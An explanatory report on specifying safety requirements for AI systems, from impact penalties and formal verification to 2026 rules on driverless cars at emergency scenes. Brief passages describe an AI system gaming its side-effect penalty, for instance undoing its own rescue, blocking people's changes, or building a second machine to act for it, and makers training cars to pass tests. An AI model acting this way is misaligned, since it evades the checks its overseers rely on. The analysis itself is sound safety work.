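For example, a robot stands in the top left corner of a grid with two rows and three columns. Its goal is the top right corner, and a vase stands in the square between them. If the robot enters that square, the vase breaks for good. There are 5 states with the vase whole and the robot in one of the other squares, and 6 with the vase broken, for 11 in total. In the simplest version, $R$ is 1 if the robot can reach a state at all and 0 if it can't. The robot can reach all 11 states while the vase is whole, but only 6 once it is broken.

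| Route | Moves | States lost | Penalty | Moves plus 5 times the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 2 | 5 of 11 | 0.45 | 4.3 |
| Around it | 4 | None | 0 | 4 |

With a weight of 5, the robot goes around the vase, although nobody told it that vases are valuable. With any weight below 4.4, it breaks the vase.

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a related penalty in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They give the system some extra goals that it doesn't pursue, and penalise any action that changes how well it could achieve them. For example, breaking a vase makes it impossible to achieve the goal of having a whole vase, but doesn't affect the goal of standing in the bottom left corner. The penalty also applies when an action makes the extra goals easier to achieve, so it discourages the system from gaining power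 as well as from breaking things. In later experiments in a more complex simulated world, Turner and colleagues found that a single randomly generated extra goal was enough to prevent many side effects.

These penalties need a default, and each choice has a known failure. If the robot compares the present with its starting state, it has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a robot that could stop a hungry person from eating sushi on a conveyor belt. If the robot instead compares the present with a world in which it never acted, it may undo its own good work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt can collect the reward and then put the vase back, so that it breaks as it would have without the robot.

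The version in the formula removes this incentive by comparing each action with what would happen if the robot did nothing from that step on. This suits a robot that can safely stand still, but a car on a bend leaves the road if it does nothing. If doing nothing would cause a crash, then destroying anything the crash would have destroyed does not count as harm.

A further weakness is that the penalties ignore what people value. A cook's robot is penalized for every egg it cracks, but little or not at all for causing pain that passes. Stuart Armstrong has also shown that a system could build a second machine to act on its behalf while its own abilities, and therefore its penalty, hardly change. A natural remedy is to measure people's abilities instead of the machine's. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, takes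 this approach with a system that tries to increase people's ability to reach a wide range of goals and gives extra weight to the people with the least power. This brings back part of the original problem, because somebody has to model what people might want and how they would act.

### Whether anyone can prove that a system avoids harm

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Joseph Halpern (who helped develop the causal account of harm) and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance for systems whose failures could be catastrophic. They propose that developers of powerful AI systems should provide the kind of proof that engineers already give for some aircraft and robots. A verifier would produce a checkable proof that the system meets a specification of acceptable effects, according to a mathematical model of how the system affects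 the world. The proof can bound the probability of failure instead of ruling it out, and the specification doesn't have to cover everything people want.

Andrew Dickson disputes this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is about symbols, and that extending strong guarantees to the most important threats in the physical world would require more accurate models of that world, and more detailed data about its present state, than anyone has. For instance, proving that a DNA synthesiser can never make anything dangerous would require a model of what any sequence would do in a human body.

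The proposal is strongest where somebody can describe the harm as a set of states. Engineers have already proved that a robot will not be moving when it touches an obstacle, and a developer could similarly prove that a synthesiser refuses every sequence on a fixed list. Dickson's objection applies when the specification is "avoid harm" in general, because the proof must cover every way an action could leave somebody worse off. It is easier to prove that a system meets a weaker specification, but that specification leaves out any harm nobody thought to list.

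A definition of harm adds a difficulty because the model must also be right about events that never happened. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines expected harm relative to an AI system's internal causal model, so a system with a wrong model could calculate that it harms nobody while it injures people. According to *Science of Safe AI*, participants in the NSF workshop listed finding a specification language that can express context-dependent rules as an open problem. But even a perfect language would not supply evidence about what would have happened otherwise. From the survival rates in the treatment example, a verifier could prove only that the drastic and mild treatments each harm at most 20% of patients. A regulator who demanded proof from those rates that a treatment harms no more than 15% would have to reject both, including the one that harms nobody.

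## Choosing how specific a safety requirement should be

A regulator who cannot get proof that a car avoids harm in general can require something narrower, such as a minimum distance from ambulances, or keep the broad duty to avoid harm and judge each case as it comes up. Lawyers call this the choice between rules and standards, and a design team faces it too when it writes its own specification.

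### When it pays to write a rule

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when somebody decides what the law requires. A *rule*, such as a ban on driving faster than 55 mph on an expressway, settles this before anyone drives, while a *standard*, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves it to a court or an official afterwards. Engineers also use "standard" for technical documents like ISO 10218, which contain many rules, so "broad duty" is a clearer name for what Kaplow meant.

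A rule costs more to write, because somebody has to research the right limit in advance. A broad duty costs more to apply, because drivers have to work out what it requires and officials have to work it out again in each case. Which is cheaper overall depends on how often the same kind of conduct recurs. If $W$ is the cost of writing the requirement and $a$ is the cost of applying it to one case, the rule is cheaper once the number of cases exceeds

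$$n=\frac{W_{\text{rule}}-W_{\text{duty}}}{a_{\text{duty}}-a_{\text{rule}}}.$$

Suppose that a rule about emergency vehicles costs $2 million to research and write, and a broad duty costs $100,000. Applying the rule costs $100 per case, because an official can do it from a video, while applying the duty costs $20,000, because it takes expert witnesses. The rule is cheaper overall from the 96th case onwards. San Francisco's fire department alone reported 74 incidents, so a rule about blocking fire crews would soon recover its cost. Few people would have paid in advance for a detailed rule about a crash like Cruise's.

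Kaplow treated simplicity as separate from whether a requirement is a rule. A rule can have many exceptions, and an official can apply a broad duty crudely. The common complaint that rules forbid harmless conduct and permit harmful conduct is therefore about simple rules. A more detailed rule leads to fewer of these mistakes but takes more effort to write and learn.

A human driver can decide at the wheel what speed is excessive, but the maker of a driverless car has to settle in advance, through code or training, how the car will respond. Someone therefore has to decide what even the broadest duty requires before the car sets off. A regulator who writes a specific rule makes that decision in public, whereas a broad duty leaves it to the maker, and outsiders may never learn how the maker decided. The maker also has to interpret a broad duty only once for a whole fleet, while the regulator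 has to examine every maker's interpretation.

### What regulators chose in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two texts on *automated driving systems*, the hardware and software that do the driving. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where authorities approve vehicles before sale, such as Japan and the EU. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the US, Canada and China, which each decide whether to make it law. Both texts require a car to present no unreasonable risk and to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The maker must show this in a *safety case*, a written argument with supporting evidence.

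The January draft also contained some narrower duties. As quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. But the draft set no numerical limits on performance, a deliberate choice according to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks the forum's documents. The Japanese co-chair explained that the texts rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

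Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the agreement on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had put the wait at roughly one month.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the US, supported adoption but objected to much of the wording. It argued that nobody can yet measure a "competent and careful" driver, that no system can promise never to cause a collision, and that local traffic laws often call for judgement. It wanted the last two requirements rewritten in terms of unreasonable risk. This is hard to reconcile with its request for objective, measurable terms, because unreasonable risk is the hardest of these ideas to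 measure. The ban on causing collisions is also less absolute than the group suggests, since a car can be in a collision without causing it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety shows that formulas can distinguish the two cases, though they do not help when something blocks the car's sensors.

The objection about the human driver is stronger. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept and calls for each maker to explain how it applies that concept, without treating any approach as better than another. Two makers could therefore pass using different imagined drivers, and the Santa Monica crash shows how much the choice of driver matters.

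In the US, makers certify their own vehicles, and the law requires federal safety standards to be objective enough to make this possible. NHTSA therefore wants to test "behavioral competencies", meaning particular things a car must be able to do, such as stopping for a school bus. The federal rulemaking agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget calls for tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview carried by Claims Journal that a maker should "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. NHTSA now has to define a pass and a fail for these competencies. The industry group had complained that the UN texts mention them without doing so.

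The US has no operative requirement yet. The agenda puts the project at its earliest stage, with a first request for comment scheduled for October 2026. Officials hope to finish before the current presidential term ends in January 2029. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* calls the planned standards the first for automated driving that can meet the law's "strict objectivity requirements". The US could also adopt the UN text, but Sidley thinks it almost certainly won't copy it into law. If it doesn't, it would have to give the forum its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). NHTSA is also preparing voluntary guidance, with comments open until 31 July 2027. Possible chapters listed on GlobalAutoRegs include safety cases and dealing with emergency crews.

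China has approved a mandatory national standard, effective 1 July 2027, for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over (Level 3) and cars that need no human driver within a designated area (Level 4). According to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026), these cars must be as safe as a "qualified and attentive human driver". China's representative told the UN forum that the national text builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. For example, a Level 3 car must perform a "minimum-risk maneuver" if its driver ignores a request to take over. China Daily describes this as bringing the car to the safest possible state. The Cruise car's stop at the kerb did not meet that description. The UN texts use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition".

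The EU already combines the two approaches. Its regulation on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, sets performance requirements and tests, and supplements them with documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Kaplow's analysis supports a mixture like this. Tests work well for failures that have happened often enough for engineers to stage them on a track, but failures nobody has thought of yet are better covered by a broad duty.

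### How a safety case works

Suppose an operator wants to show that its cars will not unreasonably delay fire and ambulance crews. Its fleet comes across 1,000 emergency scenes a week. From track tests and recorded drives, the operator estimates that the cars recognise 98% of these scenes and keep clear of them. Simulations indicate that in half of the remaining 20, a car ends up in a crew's way. The operator's logs show that remote staff move 80% of those cars before they delay anybody. The expected number of delayed crews per week is therefore

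$$1{,}000\times 0.02\times 0.5\times 0.2 = 2.$$

The operator then has to argue that two a week is not an unreasonable risk, and the regulator has to decide whether to accept the argument.

Writing all this down lets a critic challenge a particular step. For instance, the calculation assumes that remote staff can always connect to the cars, but a large fire could overload the mobile phone network, as a concert once did. Without remote help, the same fleet would delay crews five times as often.

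The main weakness of a safety case is that its writers usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An independent reviewer who looks for evidence against each claim can correct for some of this bias, but only if the system's maker supplies enough detail.

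As one proposed remedy, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) adds a layer for the safety argument to a process for designing automated driving functions, so that engineers develop the function and the argument together. This makes sense because the team can still change the car if it finds a gap during design. If it finds the gap just before launch, it will be tempted to change the argument instead.

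The UK has pointed out that Regulation No. 185 contains requirements that reviewers have no matching provision for assessing, and assessments with no matching requirement. Japan has noted that when a single AI model does everything in a car from perception to decisions, it is difficult to see why the model acted as it did or to reproduce the behaviour. Yet guidance proposed by the engineering body SAE, and listed on GlobalAutoRegs, would require the maker to find the root cause of any collision during its real-world testing. If the maker cannot get a usable explanation from the model, it has to rely more on limits outside the model, such as a safety filter.

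### One demand at four levels of detail

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about vehicles that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency told them that the technology must "get out of the way", and promised to schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. It called the problem a "functional insufficiency", the engineering term for dangerous behaviour by a car in which nothing has broken. The letter contains no distance, test or accident rate, so someone has to define how to judge whether a company has met the demand.

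**A distance rule.** The regulator could forbid a car to stand still within 30 metres of an emergency vehicle with flashing lights. The car can check this at every moment if it detects the lights, and a firefighter with a phone can record a breach. But the rule doesn't cover a car that stops on a fire hose 60 metres from the engine, or one that drives into a scene marked only by flares. US drivers also generally have to pull over and stop when an ambulance approaches, which the rule would forbid because a car at the kerb is well within 30 metres as the ambulance passes. A car that kept driving to avoid breaking the rule could end up in the ambulance's way.

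An operator could follow the letter of the 30-metre rule but defeat its purpose by having its cars wait 31 metres away, in the only lane the ambulance can use to leave. If a car breaks the rule, the operator is clearly responsible. Human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that nobody knows how NHTSA will punish companies for doing the same. Whoever set the distance at 30 metres is largely at fault if a car obeys the rule and still blocks an ambulance.

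**A tested competence.** Alternatively, the regulator could require the car to handle a set of staged emergency scenes on a track, with flashing lights, cones, smoke and an officer waving it away. The maker can run these tests before sale, and the regulator can buy a car and repeat them. The tests cover scenes that no single distance limit would fit, but they miss any scene that nobody staged. They are also weaker evidence than they look, because by the rule of three, 60 clean runs show only that the car fails in fewer than 5% of such scenes. A fleet that meets 1,000 scenes a week could still fail in up to 50 of them.

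The more repeatable a test is, the easier it is to train for. A maker could train its cars to recognise the test track's cones and officers without making them much better on real streets. Volkswagen went further with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and fully controlled the exhaust only during them. The regulator can make this harder by varying the scenes, although makers then know less about what they have to pass. The maker who certified the car is responsible for a false certificate, but if the car passed honestly and later blocks a crew, the maker can point to the result. Passing the test should therefore not be its only obligation. Software updates also make old results less relevant. The UN texts limit this problem a little by assuming that cars don't change their driving behaviour by learning on the road.

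A regulator could instead set a maximum rate, such as two delayed crews per 1,000 emergency scenes. This rate counts any kind of reported obstruction, including the fire hose, and the operator can decide how to stay within it. But measuring the rate takes many scenes. A new operator would need about 1,500 scenes without a delay to show that it meets the limit, which would take nearly three years if its cars encountered ten scenes a week.

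The rate also doesn't measure severity. A night on which forty cars trap one ambulance counts as a single delayed crew, and so does a car that delays a fire engine by three seconds. An operator can also meet the limit without preventing any delays by broadening what it counts as a scene. Six delays in 1,000 scenes is three times the limit, but if the operator counts all 5,000 sirens its cars detect as scenes, the rate falls to 1.2 per 1,000 and it complies. Fire departments should therefore help to define and count the scenes. The operator is accountable only for exceeding the limit, so if it stays below, no one is accountable to a patient whose ambulance was delayed by one of its cars.

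The duty to pose **no unreasonable risk** covers all of these cases in principle. Experts can review the maker's safety case before the car goes on the road, and a regulator or court can judge a failure afterwards. Neither the car nor the firefighter at the scene can apply the duty in real time. In practice, it misses whatever the reviewers don't think to ask about.

The maker also has some control over whether a risk counts as unreasonable. Under SAE's proposed guidance, a performance problem would be treated as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity within the conditions the maker has declared for the system, called its *operational design domain*. A maker could try to meet only the letter of the duty by declaring emergency scenes outside the domain. That would not help the fire crew, because a car has to recognise a scene before it can stay out of it.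 NHTSA, in its letter, also rejects the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases". If a car does block a crew, the maker has to answer for it, but its accuser has to show that the risk was unreasonable, which is difficult with a single blocked ambulance.

### What each level gains and loses

| | Distance rule | Tested competence | Rate | No unreasonable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable while running | Yes, if the car detects the lights | No, the tests take place beforehand | No, it takes many scenes | No, it takes expert judgement |
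| Provable | Yes, within a model of the car and the street | For the staged scenes, with some statistical confidence beyond them | Statistically, for the software that produced the record | No, reviewers can only find the argument convincing or not |
| Coverage of new situations | Poor | Scenes that resemble the staged ones | Anything that somebody reports | Everything in principle |
| Room for evasion | Stop just outside the distance | Train for the test | Change what counts as a scene or a delay | Choose convenient assumptions or conditions |
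| Cost in caution | High, because it forbids harmless stops | Moderate, because cars may avoid anything that looks like the test | Low, because the operator chooses where to be careful | Hard to predict |

The last cell is uncertain because a maker that doesn't know what a regulator will accept may avoid hospitals and fire stations altogether, or may take a chance and do very little. This makes Morrison's wish for certainty reasonable, even though a maker can be certain that its system will pass a test without being certain how it will behave on the street.

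A car can follow the distance rule in real time but may still do the wrong thing. The broad duty excludes the wrong thing but doesn't specify what the car should do. Because these weaknesses are nearly opposite, it is better to use both requirements than to search for a single ideal level of specificity between them.

### Combining a broad duty with explicit limits

The team or regulator first states the broad duty, for example that the fleet must not delay or endanger an emergency crew when a competent and careful driver would have avoided doing so. Meeting the explicit limits should not excuse a breach of this duty, or operators will aim only to meet the limits. US law already works partly this way. NHTSA can require a recall for a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and compliance with a federal vehicle standard does not by itself exempt a maker from common-law liability.

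Next come explicit limits for the situations that recur most often. The team can derive them from the losses it wants to prevent, as in hazard analysis, and rank them for cases in which they conflict. Four limits would cover much of what fire crews complain about:

- When stopped, the car leaves at least 3.5 metres of clear road beside it, enough for a fire engine.
- It starts to move within 10 seconds when a firefighter or police officer waves it on.
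- The operator answers calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.
- The operator sends no more cars into a street where crews are working.

The numbers are placeholders, but lawmakers are already considering limits of this type. Fischer (2026) reports in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that a bill introduced after NHTSA's warning would require emergency hotlines, digital boundaries to keep cars out of certain areas, and enforceable performance standards.

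Even a detailed limit can leave the hardest question unanswered. Under draft UN guidance that the UK proposed, a maker needs a strategy for responding to instructions such as "give way" or "move out of the way". The maker may use remote staff, or let a police officer get in and drive. Morrison objects to relying on emergency crews, since "they're not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off". A duty to respond to instructions is compatible with both positions, so an explicit limit has to state whether the crew should ever have to move the car. Morrison seems right, because a crew at a fire needs all its people for the fire.

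Another part of the UN draft shows why the limits need a ranking. After a collision, a car must stay stopped unless a "road safety agent", such as a police officer, directs it to move. This rule is close to the one Cruise's car lacked, and it conflicts with the duty to clear the road in the same way. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that in many places no such person will arrive quickly, so the specification should also identify who else can confirm that nobody is under the car.

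The team then writes the argument that links the limits to the duty. For each limit, it states which delays the limit prevents, gives the supporting evidence, and estimates how many delays remain. In the earlier calculation, two crews a week were still delayed. If the team cannot explain how a limit serves the duty, it should remove the limit or look for the missing reason. If no limit covers part of the duty, such as recognising a scene from smoke alone, the team has to cite something else, perhaps a learned classifier and its test results.

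The number of limits a regulator should write depends partly on how far it trusts the company. In the ASIMOV tests of robot constitutions, longer lists of rules helped mainly when the model's own judgement was bad. A regulator could likewise give an operator with a long, good record more freedom than a newcomer, although Waymo's school-bus failures show that even operators with good records still need specific limits.

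Incident reports test both the limits and the argument. Suppose that fire departments report six delayed crews a week instead of the expected two. If the operator's logs show that the cars recognised only 94% of the scenes, not 98%, the calculation gives 1,000 × 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 6, which accounts for the difference. The operator then has to improve recognition, and can add a temporary limit, such as a maximum of 15 km/h near any flashing light that the car cannot identify. If recognition was as good as claimed and the cars obeyed every limit, a limit is probably missing. Reports can also show that a limit is too strict, for instance if cars keep driving past waiting passengers because no kerb leaves 3.5 metres free.

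Kaplow's break-even point helps a regulator decide when a new kind of incident deserves its own rule. The regulator can judge the first few cases under the broad duty and write a rule if they keep recurring. The formula includes the costs of writing and applying the law but not the cost of injuries, so a single incident can also justify a rule if it is serious enough.

This only works if the right incidents are reported to the regulator. Sandhu and colleagues write that the UN texts require makers to report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. The reportable events they list include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the declared conditions. A car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything may not fit any of these, so a regulator who wants such cases reported should list them. The industry group is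 worried about over-reporting. It notes that a threshold of "medical attention" could include somebody who gets a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a car may need towing after damage to one sensor. Separate categories for minor and serious events would address most of that concern while still ensuring that minor events are reported.

Some warning signs appear before anyone is delayed or hurt. The European Commission tested two of them on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Neither measure would detect a car blocking the exit of a fire station, so the operator also needs to give the fire crew an easy way to report it.
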